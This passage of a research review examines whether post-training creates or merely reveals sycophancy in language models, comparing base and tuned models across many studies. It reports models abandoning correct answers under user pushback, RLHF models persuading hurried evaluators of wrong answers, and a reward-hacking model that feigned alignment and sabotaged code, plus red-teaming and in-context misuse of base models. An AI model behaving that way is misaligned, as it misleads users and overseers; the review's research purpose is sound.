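The results changed when the user spoke after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues first tried an objection that gave no reason or alternative answer: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into five equal groups by firmness and compared how often the model abandoned its answer in each group.

When met with a bare objection, the base models of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral abandoned at most 20% of their answers in every group except the two in which Qwen2.5 was least sure. The released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers, and Llama 3.1 Instruct abandoned nearly all of them. Even among their firmest answers, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52%. At equal firmness, every post-trained checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its base model did. These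 results fit the increase account, except on one dataset, whose questions had only two options.

SFT was enough to produce sycophancy. Tülu 3 was sycophantic most often after SFT, and DPO then reduced the rate. In OLMo 2 the rate rose across SFT, DPO and the final stage, but there is no base figure for comparison because the base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

Naming an alternative had a much larger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", post-trained models switched on 61% to 100% of questions. The same sentence had changed their answers on 12% to 52% when it came before the question. At every post-trained stage, OLMo 2 switched on all of its firmest answers, and Mistral Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct switched on nearly all of theirs. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treats the user's view as evidence should switch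 less often on its firmer answers. Qwen2.5 Instruct did this, switching on nearly all of its least firm answers but only a quarter of its firmest. Post-training can therefore produce a model that switches less often when its answer is firmer, but most of these recipes did not.

The researchers put the base models' conversations in the chat format of their post-trained versions. A base model may never have seen that format's special markers, so it might keep its answer because it doesn't treat the objection as an objection. Yao and colleagues checked the format for claims placed before the question and found that it neither created nor removed the effect there. This is only partly reassuring about objections made in a second turn. They also tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 at up to 72 billion parameters. The larger base models were little firmer than the small ones, so the contrast in firmness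 is not limited to small models, but these larger runs tested only claims in the prompt, not objections in conversation.

### Why base models gave way on SycEval

The two studies conflict most clearly on Llama 3.1's base model, which both tested. It lost 59% of its correct answers on SycEval, but at most about 20% when Yao and colleagues simply objected to them. The tests differ in several ways that could explain the gap, but only one of these explanations has direct evidence.

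Every rebuttal in SycEval names a wrong answer, and the stronger ones add a claim of expertise, an invented justification or an invented journal article. Yao and colleagues compared bare objections with named alternatives on the same model, and naming an alternative was enough to make Llama 3.1's base model switch about half the time. This explains most of the gap for that model. It may explain less for others, because Mistral's base model still kept its firmest answers when the user named an alternative.

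The remaining explanations are inferences. Half of SycEval's rebuttals come before the question, as a note stating what the answer is. These resemble the claims in prompts that Yao and colleagues found can sway base models, so the overall SycEval score combines two behaviours that may have different origins. For the other half, the base model's prompt ends with "Revised Answer:". A model trained to continue text could plausibly give a different answer simply because "revised" implies a change, whatever answer it would otherwise give.

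SycEval also requires the model to write out an answer, which a judge then marks. A base model may get a maths problem right once and wrong the next time for reasons unrelated to the rebuttal. SycEval uses eight prompts per question, but none is a neutral follow-up such as "Please give your final answer", which would show how often this happens. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the probabilities of the answer letters, but their method doesn't show what a model would say in a longer reply.

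Finally, the two groups counted different questions. Yang and colleagues excluded questions where the model's first answer was a refusal or off-topic. Yao and colleagues excluded cases where the model stopped answering with a letter, which removed the OLMo 2 base model entirely. Each comparison therefore includes only base models that could answer in the required format, and these may also respond differently to users than the base models that couldn't.

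Another possibility is that base models tend to repeat an answer that is already in the text. After a bare objection, the only answer to repeat is the model's own, whereas a rebuttal adds a second. SycEval provides some support for this because it also gives true rebuttals to wrong answers. On medical questions, SmolLM3's base model gave up right answers to false rebuttals 66.1% of the time and wrong answers to true rebuttals 66.2% of the time. For Llama 3.1's base model, the figures were 61.2% and 61.0%. These two models apparently followed rebuttals whether or not they were true. OLMo 3's base model does not fit the pattern, since it followed 84.1% of false rebuttals but only 62.6% of true ones.

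If repetition explains most of the base models' failures, those failures involve no preference for pleasing the user. They still count towards prevalence, because a user who contradicts a right answer would still get a wrong one. But they would be a poor guide to the source of an assistant's sycophancy, because a base model could get the same score by copying that an assistant gets by giving in.

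### Other cues and other models

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base and post-trained models from five families and concluded that post-training largely creates susceptibility to misleading cues. They tested seven cues, including a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, irrelevant facts, wrong worked examples and an invented earlier turn in which the assistant had already chosen the wrong answer. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue and chose the cue's answer with it.

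| Family | Flips, base model | Flips, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These are counts, not rates, so a base model that answered few questions correctly in this format would also have few flips. Gupta and colleagues also give rates for OLMo 2. The base model flipped on 5.3% of the questions it knew, and the model after SFT flipped on 57.7%. The number of questions each model knew therefore doesn't explain the difference, and by far the largest change again came at SFT, not at the preference stage.

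Yao and colleagues suggest that Gupta and colleagues' findings fit with theirs, because Gupta's team counted flips while Yao's measured push. But Yao's team also counted flips, and their post-trained models flipped less often than the base models when the claim came before the question. Gupta's team found the reverse in four of five model families. In their tests, Llama 3.1's base model flipped only 11 times across all seven cues, which included a user's suggestion much like the one Yao's team used. The two studies' prompts differ in wording and length, and Gupta's team gave the base and post-trained models identical text. No published test shows which difference matters, so the conflict is unresolved.

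The two groups agree more closely about what happens inside base models. Gupta and colleagues tested whether a base model's activations could predict which questions its post-trained version would get wrong because of a cue. Some questions are harder than others, so they subtracted the predictive power of the questions alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the activations added 0.17 when the cue was a user's suggestion, but only 0.03 on average for five of the other cues. Base models appear to register an explicit suggestion even where they rarely act on it, which is compatible with the small but consistent effect that Yao and colleagues measured.

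Most of the seven cues do not involve pleasing anyone. When Gupta and colleagues inserted an invented earlier answer from the assistant, the final OLMo 2 model followed it about 99% of the time. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the same model changed all of its firmest answers when the user named an alternative. One explanation for both results is that post-training made OLMo 2 follow the most recently stated answer, whoever stated it. Calling the second result sycophancy describes what the user experiences but may misdescribe the cause. However, Gupta and colleagues found that the cues "the user suggests an answer" and "the assistant already gave an answer" corresponded to different directions in the models' activations, which is evidence against a single cause.

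Unlike the other models in the table, Qwen2.5 flipped more often before post-training than after. Its developers had used earlier post-trained Qwen models to filter and write some of its pretraining data. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have made the base model behave partly like an assistant, though they could not test this. If they are right, a recent base model may already have picked up some effects of post-training from its pretraining text, so it is no longer a clean baseline.

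Another apparent conflict probably comes from a misunderstanding of the term "base model". Yao and colleagues write that *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) found base models abandoning their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. The paper does report such rates, 40.7% for Gemma 3 4B and 51.7% for Llama 3.2 3B, on TruthfulQA questions that the models had first answered correctly. But at least once it uses "base model" to mean a model without the paper's own intervention, which changes the model's activations during use. The replies it prints open with phrases like "You're right to question me! My previous answer was a common interpretation", which sound like a trained assistant. If the models were assistants, as seems likely, their rates are in line with those of Yao and colleagues' released models and provide no evidence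 about base models.

The experiments by Genadi and colleagues show that sycophancy can be adjusted after training. A system prompt telling the model to stay truthful and not to agree blindly reduced Llama 3.2's sycophancy rate from 51.7% to 37.5%, but had no effect on Gemma 3. Changing the activations of selected attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, lowered the rates to 25.0% for Llama 3.2 and 34.4% for Gemma 3. Those heads attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology.

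According to Yao and colleagues, Blank and colleagues (2026) found that models' tendency to give way to similar challenges grows mainly at the preference stage. But Tülu 3 became less likely to give way at that stage, and OLMo 2 became more likely to at every stage measured. The training recipe evidently matters, but comparing released checkpoints can't isolate the part responsible, because each stage changes the data, the training method and the amount of training together.

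## Training experiments that start from the same model

Tülu 3 became slightly less likely during its preference stage to drop a correct answer when a user objected, while OLMo 3 became much more likely to. The two releases differ in too many ways to show why. To find the cause, researchers would have to take copies of one model from before the preference stage and train them in different ways.

Copies of a model share its size, its pretraining and any fine-tuning it has already had. If a researcher changes one part of the training between two copies and they then behave differently, the cause must be either that part or chance. Repeating the runs tests whether it was chance. In a weaker design, the researcher trains one copy and compares it with the model before that training. This shows that the training changed the behaviour, but not which part was responsible.

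The starting model matters too, because an experiment that starts from an SFT model tests the preference stage alone.

### Sycophancy from innocuous preference data

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) started from the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, then challenged the answers with eleven objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research had proved the answer wrong. The SFT checkpoint switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time. The rate rose to 32% after OLMo 3's DPO stage and stayed about the same after RLVR.

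Nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs come from delta learning, a shortcut in which nobody compares the answers. A large model, Qwen3-32B, writes every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, writes every rejected answer, on the assumption that the large model's will be better. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 chose among answers from a pool of 23 models. When Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on the delta-learning pairs alone, it gave way 35% of the time. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone raised the rate less than half as much as training on the full dataset.

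They then swapped the labels, so that DPO favoured the tiny model's answers. The prompts and answers stayed the same, but the rate fell from 35% to 0.6%, so the direction of the preference caused the difference. This is some of the clearest evidence in the field, although the low figure may make the reversed model look better than it is. The score counts only correct answers that the model abandoned, so a model that ignored every objection, including justified ones, would score zero.

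Blank and colleagues' explanation starts from what DPO learns when one model C writes all the preferred answers and another model R writes all the rejected ones. The reward that best accounts for such labels is

r(y) = log( p_C(y) / p_R(y) )

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y. Anything C does more often than R earns a positive reward, whether or not the developer wanted it. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B on the same test. In 15 further runs with different pairs of teachers, the log of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Larger teachers tended to be more sycophantic as well as more capable, so the ratio may partly stand in for a gap in ability.

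The data looks harmless. Only 4% of it is conversations with more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in only 11 examples, and none of those rewards giving in to the user. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to comparisons that favour agreement, but the comparisons in this data mostly penalised agreement with falsehoods, and sycophancy still rose. The sycophancy must have spread from the prompts in the data to a situation that the data hardly contains.

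Blank and colleagues also removed the 60,000 pairs that a detection method had linked most closely to sycophancy, but this did not make the trained model less sycophantic. Training on a random 75,000 pairs was enough to produce the full increase. The contrast between preferred and rejected answers mattered more than the preferred answers, since supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. Six other methods that learn from such contrasts raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO.

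The same experiment largely resolves the puzzle about Tülu 3. Its developers had used a GPT judge to choose between answers from many models, and sycophancy fell slightly. Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and SFT checkpoint but used the two Qwen models to write the answers, and sycophancy more than doubled. The preference stage can thus raise or lower sycophancy in the same model, depending on which models wrote the answers, even without human raters who enjoy flattery.

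These runs cover models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy, with no base-model measurement. A related experiment suggests that the problem also occurs outside delta learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes DPO runs on subsets of an older preference dataset, Tulu 2.5. The researchers selected pairs by how much instructing another model to be sycophantic, or misaligned, would shift it towards the preferred answer. In every student model, training on the selected pairs produced more of the targeted trait than training on a random subset. Blank and colleagues reproduced this kind of result on Tulu 2.5, but the selection added less than 3% on OLMo 3's delta-learning pairs. They think the effect was small there because the signal is already spread through all the pairs.

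### What raters and reward models prefer

Human raters also reward agreement, though only mildly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published data on helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

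Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with the user with answers that corrected the user. The reward model scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

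The 95% figure overstates the bias in ordinary training. Each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, as judged by a similar reward model. People wrote the bare corrections, which were not selected in this way. The crowdworkers had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions themselves. Raters who shared the user's mistake might well have done worse.

Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy in Claude 2 during reinforcement learning on this reward and found that two forms increased. In feedback sycophancy, the model praises an argument more if the user claims to like it. In mimicry, the model repeats the user's mistake about who wrote a poem, even though it can identify the real poet. But sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, and they concluded that pretraining and SFT had probably contributed to it.

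A second experiment compared two reward models on the same answers. For each prompt, a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful wrote 32 answers, and each reward model picked the best. One was Claude 2's reward model, and the other was the same model with an explicit request for truthful answers placed before each conversation. The ordinary reward model consistently picked more sycophantic answers than the one given the request, so its preferences made the selected answers somewhat less honest.

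Yet using the ordinary reward model to pick the best of Claude 1.3's answers reduced both mimicry and the tendency to adopt a user's mistaken answer, whereas training Claude 2 with the same reward model increased mimicry. The starting models, prompts and optimisation methods all differed, and any of these differences could explain the opposite results. A reward model's preferences alone are therefore not enough to predict the effect of training on them.

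### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch, which is another way to win a rater's approval besides sycophancy. For reading comprehension, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers and argue for its choice, using questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 7B on correct solutions to problems from the APPS dataset. They then trained each of these SFT models with PPO.

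The reading task had two versions of the reward, one from a model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from a model trained on votes from ChatbotArena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. For programming, there was too little human data to train a reward model. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward only imitates human judgement, but its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the evaluators' correlation with one another (0.63).

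Paid evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced each answer. They had three minutes for each reading question, which came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and ten minutes for each program. "False approval" in the table means calling a wrong answer correct, counted only on questions that both the SFT model and the RLHF model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | False approval, SFT model | False approval, after RLHF |
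|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent as long on the RLHF models' answers to reading questions as on those from the models before RLHF, and slightly longer on their programs, so they had not become lazier.

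Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. The flawed reward therefore explains the false approvals, not reinforcement learning alone. This comparison makes the study much stronger than a before-and-after measurement.

The word "mislead" may suggest more cunning than is needed to explain the results. Both the SFT and RLHF models made up evidence, but the SFT model's was sometimes nonsensical, and the model could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The RLHF model's arguments were more consistent. A model that can't find the right answer but learns to argue better will win more approval for its wrong answers without aiming to deceive anyone. The programs are more worrying because, after RLHF, wrong ones were harder to read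 and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, including tests the model had never seen. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the SFT model's more readable program passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

The model fabricated evidence before RLHF, and RLHF made the fabrications convincing. Whether RLHF made the model worse or revealed existing behaviour depends on whether the behaviour in question is inventing evidence or convincing people with it. The second increased, and it matters more to a busy person relying on the answer. The result applies to hurried judges and 7-billion-parameter models, and the study doesn't include unhurried judges for comparison.

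### One recipe, five outcomes

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) started from four base models, Llama 7B and three sizes of Pythia (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). They first trained each model with SFT on the preferred answers in Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained one copy of the resulting model with PPO and another with DPO. They measured five behaviours at every stage.

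| Behaviour | Change from base model to final model | Where most of the change came |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | No clear change | Slight rise at SFT, then a fall |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | From under 40% to over 80% | SFT |
| Failing to call a wrong action wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, with further gains afterwards |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Down 25% on average | SFT |
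| Revealing private details | Up 12% on average | Preference stage |

RLHF thus made the same models worse in some ways and better in another. The toxicity result shows how the stages can have opposite effects. Of the preferred answers in the training data, 5.7% scored as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. During SFT, the model learns to copy the preferred answers, including the toxic ones. The preference stage then trains it on comparisons in which the less toxic answer is usually preferred.

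Two of the other results may both come from the models becoming readier to say "Yes". Li and colleagues measured prejudice by asking the models whether they agreed with 1,152 statements, all of them stereotypes, and counting how often they said "Yes". They measured ethics by describing 983 actions, all of them wrong, asking whether each was wrong and counting how often the models said "No". A model that became readier to say "Yes" would therefore look both more prejudiced and more ethical. Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the rise in prejudice, and a habit of saying "Yes" could be part of that sycophancy. Adding unobjectionable statements and harmless actions to the tests would show how much of each result comes from this habit. Perez and colleagues avoided the problem by balancing "Yes" and "No".

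The privacy result is easier to interpret. A user gives the model someone's phone number, tells it to keep the number private, then asks for it. The models became more likely to reveal it, and this is the study's clearest example of an increase that came mostly from preference training rather than SFT. Li and colleagues attribute this to comparisons that reward helpfulness, which is plausible because the model is doing what the user most recently asked.

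### A bias that standard preference data barely touched

Preference training may hardly change some behaviours. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for racism that appears only when nobody mentions race, in a preprint titled *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, which *Nature* later published as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, some with the same meaning, and compared how strongly each model associated adjectives such as "lazy" or "brilliant" with the writer.

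Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with text-davinci-003, which did. They rated the adjectives each model most associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt mentioned race, the average rating rose from −0.2 for GPT-3 to 1.0 for text-davinci-003. When only the dialect differed, the averages were −1.1 and −1.0, not a significant difference. They concluded that feedback training hides racism that remains in models at a deeper level.

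The gap between overt and covert attitudes widened because the overt ones improved, so the paper doesn't show that RLHF made covert racism worse. The two models also didn't share a starting point, since text-davinci-003 did not descend from the original GPT-3. The comparison was small enough that it could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the Llama 3 8B base model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using DPO, RLOO (a reinforcement learning method) and ORPO (a method similar to DPO). The base model associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with standard English. This pattern remained after training with all three methods, and after two more rounds of training on the same data. A different base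 model, Mistral 7B, also kept its own pattern. Associations with explicitly named racial groups changed more, although the measurements were noisy.

The covert associations changed even less when SFT came before DPO. The average change in a trait's association with the dialect was 0.175 when DPO followed pretraining directly and 0.053 when it followed SFT. These are differences in log ratios, equivalent to shifts of about 19% and 5% in relative probability. Barnhart and colleagues describe this as SFT "calcifying" the biases.

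The researchers conclude that RLHF is inadequate for mitigating covert bias, but their experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. Anthropic's comparisons were not designed to address dialect, so one would expect training on them to have little effect on dialect bias. The researchers also used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the originals unchanged, and they acknowledge that full training might have had more effect. Meta's own assistant, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had much more post-training and showed a flatter pattern, but it still associated most traits with standard English.

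For this bias, then, the unnoticed form of the pre-existing account fits well.

### The placebo reward

Most of these experiments lack a control that medical researchers would insist on. A patient may improve after taking a pill for reasons unrelated to the drug, so doctors compare the drug with a placebo. A language model may likewise change during reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to what the reward favours. The equivalent of a placebo is a reward that carries no information, such as a coin toss for each answer. The total change then splits into two parts:

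after real reward − start = (after placebo − start) + (after real reward − after placebo)

Suppose a model flatters users in 10% of conversations before RLHF and 30% after it. A second copy of the original model gets the same training, but with coin tosses in place of the raters' choices. If that copy still flatters users 10% of the time, the raters' preferences account for the whole rise. If it flatters them 27% of the time, the preferences account for only 3 of the 20 points, and the other 17 come from the training process.

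A coin toss might seem incapable of teaching anything. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each answer y pushes the model's weights by (r − r̄) · ∇log π(y), where r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the average reward and ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes the answer more likely. If the reward is independent of the answer, the average push is

E[ (r − r̄) · ∇log π(y) ] = E[ r − r̄ ] · E[ ∇log π(y) ] = 0

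Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, nevertheless found a large effect when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, by RLVR with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when rewards marked answers correctly. The model already tended to reason by writing Python code, which it could not run, and Shao and colleagues found that it did so much more often as training went on. Random rewards could not have taught it to write code or do mathematics, so they must have brought out something it had learned in pretraining.

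Their explanation involves clipping, a rule in practical algorithms that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. A limit of 20% lets a token at 50% rise to 60%, but a token at 1% only to 1.2%. Clipping thus breaks the symmetry in the equation above and can favour what the model already tends to do.

Other researchers dispute how much of the gain was real. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's own gains mostly vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. MATH-500 problems may also have been in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops this explanation and hypothesizes that training with spurious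 rewards switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports random-reward runs on training problems that its authors believe Qwen had not seen. It attributes the effect of clipping mainly to a change in how widely the model spreads its probability. Even if the training problems were new to Qwen, it may have memorised the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* also describes evidence that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a signal and that gains occur in other model families, and it treats the question as open.

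A newer experiment is evidence that the effect isn't just a quirk of Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards. The prompts contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem. Even so, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% within 500 steps. The result was very different without the instruction. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Apparently the instruction drew out useful behaviour, and some of the random updates then reinforced it.

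These experiments measured mathematics, not flattery or deceit, so it is a guess that bad habits respond in the same way. If they do, a model with a latent habit of flattering people could do so more often after RLHF, even if its raters were indifferent to flattery. The raters would not be to blame in that case. Post-training would have made flattery more common, as the increase account holds, but the habit would have existed beforehand, as the pre-existing account holds.

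This possibility weakens any result that rests on a single run, including the rise in sycophancy during Claude 2's training and Li and colleagues' findings on privacy. It weakens Wen and colleagues' result much less, because they changed the reward and got a different result from the same algorithm. It weakens Blank and colleagues' label swap least, because an effect of training in general can't explain why opposite labels moved the same model in opposite directions. Assigning the labels at random would be an easy placebo for DPO.

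### Misbehaviour from a reward without human preferences

Reinforcement learning can also make a model much worse when the reward doesn't depend on human preferences. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. They started from a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either by training it further on documents describing them or by including them in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training. The reward came from automatic checks on the code, not from human raters or a model of their preferences.

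The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the reward had never favoured. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code, including code for the study itself. This supports the increase account for post-training as a whole, but it isn't evidence about preference training. The researchers had also given the model knowledge of how to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training would lead to this behaviour.

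MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to correct the misalignment using RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but remained misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent. RLHF had partly suppressed a behaviour that an earlier stage of post-training had created. Someone who tested the model only before and after RLHF would see this partial suppression and might wrongly attribute the behaviour to pretraining.

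The study also compared training runs that used the same reward but different instructions. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but was much less likely to develop the wider misbehaviour. What a model learns from a reward therefore depends partly on how the prompt frames the rewarded behaviour, so a controlled experiment has to use the same training prompts as well as the same starting model.

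## How much effort elicits bad behaviour before and after RLHF

Most of these training experiments measured behaviour on fixed sets of questions. To find out whether training makes a behaviour easier to bring out, researchers have to try equally hard to elicit it from the base model and the finished assistant.

### The same attackers against four kinds of model

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, came close to this design early on. Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. The Anthropic researchers paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to get a model to produce harmful text in short conversations. They assigned workers to models at random without telling them which model they had. At each turn the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end rated the attack's success from 0 to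 4.

The models came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types. A preference model, trained to predict which replies the workers found less harmful, scored every reply. The researchers used the worst score in each conversation as its harm score.

| Type | How the researchers made it | Attacks | Harm score as size grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Base model with one sample conversation in its prompt | 5,152 | Flat |
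| Prompted | Base model with fourteen sample conversations showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | Prompted model, showing only the 2 least harmful of 16 replies | 3,981 | Flat |
| RLHF | Prompted model trained to score well with the preference model | 7,871 | Less harmful |

The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones. Rejection sampling produced the most resistant models, though they often resisted by being evasive. At 52 billion parameters, the RLHF model matched the rejection sampling model on the harm score. The workers differed greatly in skill, and about 50 of them made about 80% of the attacks, but the results held when the researchers adjusted for this. RLHF therefore made harmful text harder for these attackers to elicit from the largest model, which is the opposite of what the increase account predicts.

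However, the harm score makes the RLHF models look better than they are, because they had been trained to do well on it. The preference model had also learned from the same crowd's attacks on the prompted model, so the RLHF models had in effect been trained against these attackers. The attackers' own ratings avoid the first problem. The attackers rated roughly 35% of all attacks as successful, and their ratings showed no clear trend with model size for any model type, including RLHF.

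Those ratings are noisy too. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with one another and with the attacker was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 with the ratings reduced to success or failure.

The result also applies only to crowdworkers' efforts. Ganguli and colleagues informally tested the models themselves and found a type of attack that worked on the RLHF model by exploiting its helpfulness. This type of attack does not appear in the crowdworkers' data. More skilled attackers might therefore have found a smaller gap between the models, or none.

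### What base models do with harmful requests

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, despite having had no safety training. Their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random. By contrast, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states that base models do not refuse harmful requests.

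Two of the three models could have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's replies, which were common on the web by the time they were trained. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, learned from text that predates ChatGPT, and it still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and were often some version of "I don't understand" or "I don't know how". According to *Base LLMs refuse too*, such replies are probably common on the internet even without ChatGPT. The test counted any reply that opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" as a refusal, so it did not distinguish unwillingness from ignorance.

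Counting harmful answers instead of refusals gives a larger gap between base models and assistants. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, sent 330 harmful requests to two base models and their post-trained versions, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests before post-training and 0% after it, and Gemma 7B went from 85.4% to 2.1%. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compared four Llama and Gemma base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and toxic output also fell in every pair.

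For direct requests, then, the evidence fits well with the view that the harmful behaviour was already there and RLHF suppressed it. But the size of the drop depends on how the researchers prompted the base model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes a base model that gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time with one prompt format and 42.4% of the time with another that differed only in punctuation and spacing. A researcher who used only the first format would conclude that the base model was already as safe as a good assistant. One commenter on the LessWrong post found something similar with Pythia 12B, an older base model. It refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare format and all of them when the prompt first described a polite and helpful assistant, although many of those refusals were of the incompetent kind.

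Examples in the prompt can push a base model towards complying with malicious requests. In *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) put 240 malicious questions to base models, with and without examples of compliant answers. For comparison, they also tested chat versions that they had fine-tuned to be harmful. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail, and the table gives the averages.

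| Family | Base model, question alone | Base model, with examples | Chat version, after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 4.30 | 3.93 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.83 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.13 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 2.24 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| InternLM 7B | 2.59 | 3.99 | 2.96 |

Base models can therefore give answers as harmful as those of a deliberately corrupted assistant, without further training. However, the average scores are a poor measure of danger. When given a standard set of examples meant to make it behave like a good assistant, Llama 2 70B scored only 1.22 for relevance, which measures how well an answer obeys the malicious request. Its average was still 3.29, higher than with the question alone, because its replies were clear and accurate.

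With the compliant examples, Llama 2 7B's relevance score rose from 3.93 to 4.44, while its depth score nearly doubled, from 2.01 to 3.93. The base model had mostly attempted to answer already, and the examples mainly improved the quality of its answers. Wang and colleagues did not report giving the same examples to unaltered chat models, so their study can't show whether base or chat models are easier to misuse with equal effort.

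### Better answers and easier instructions

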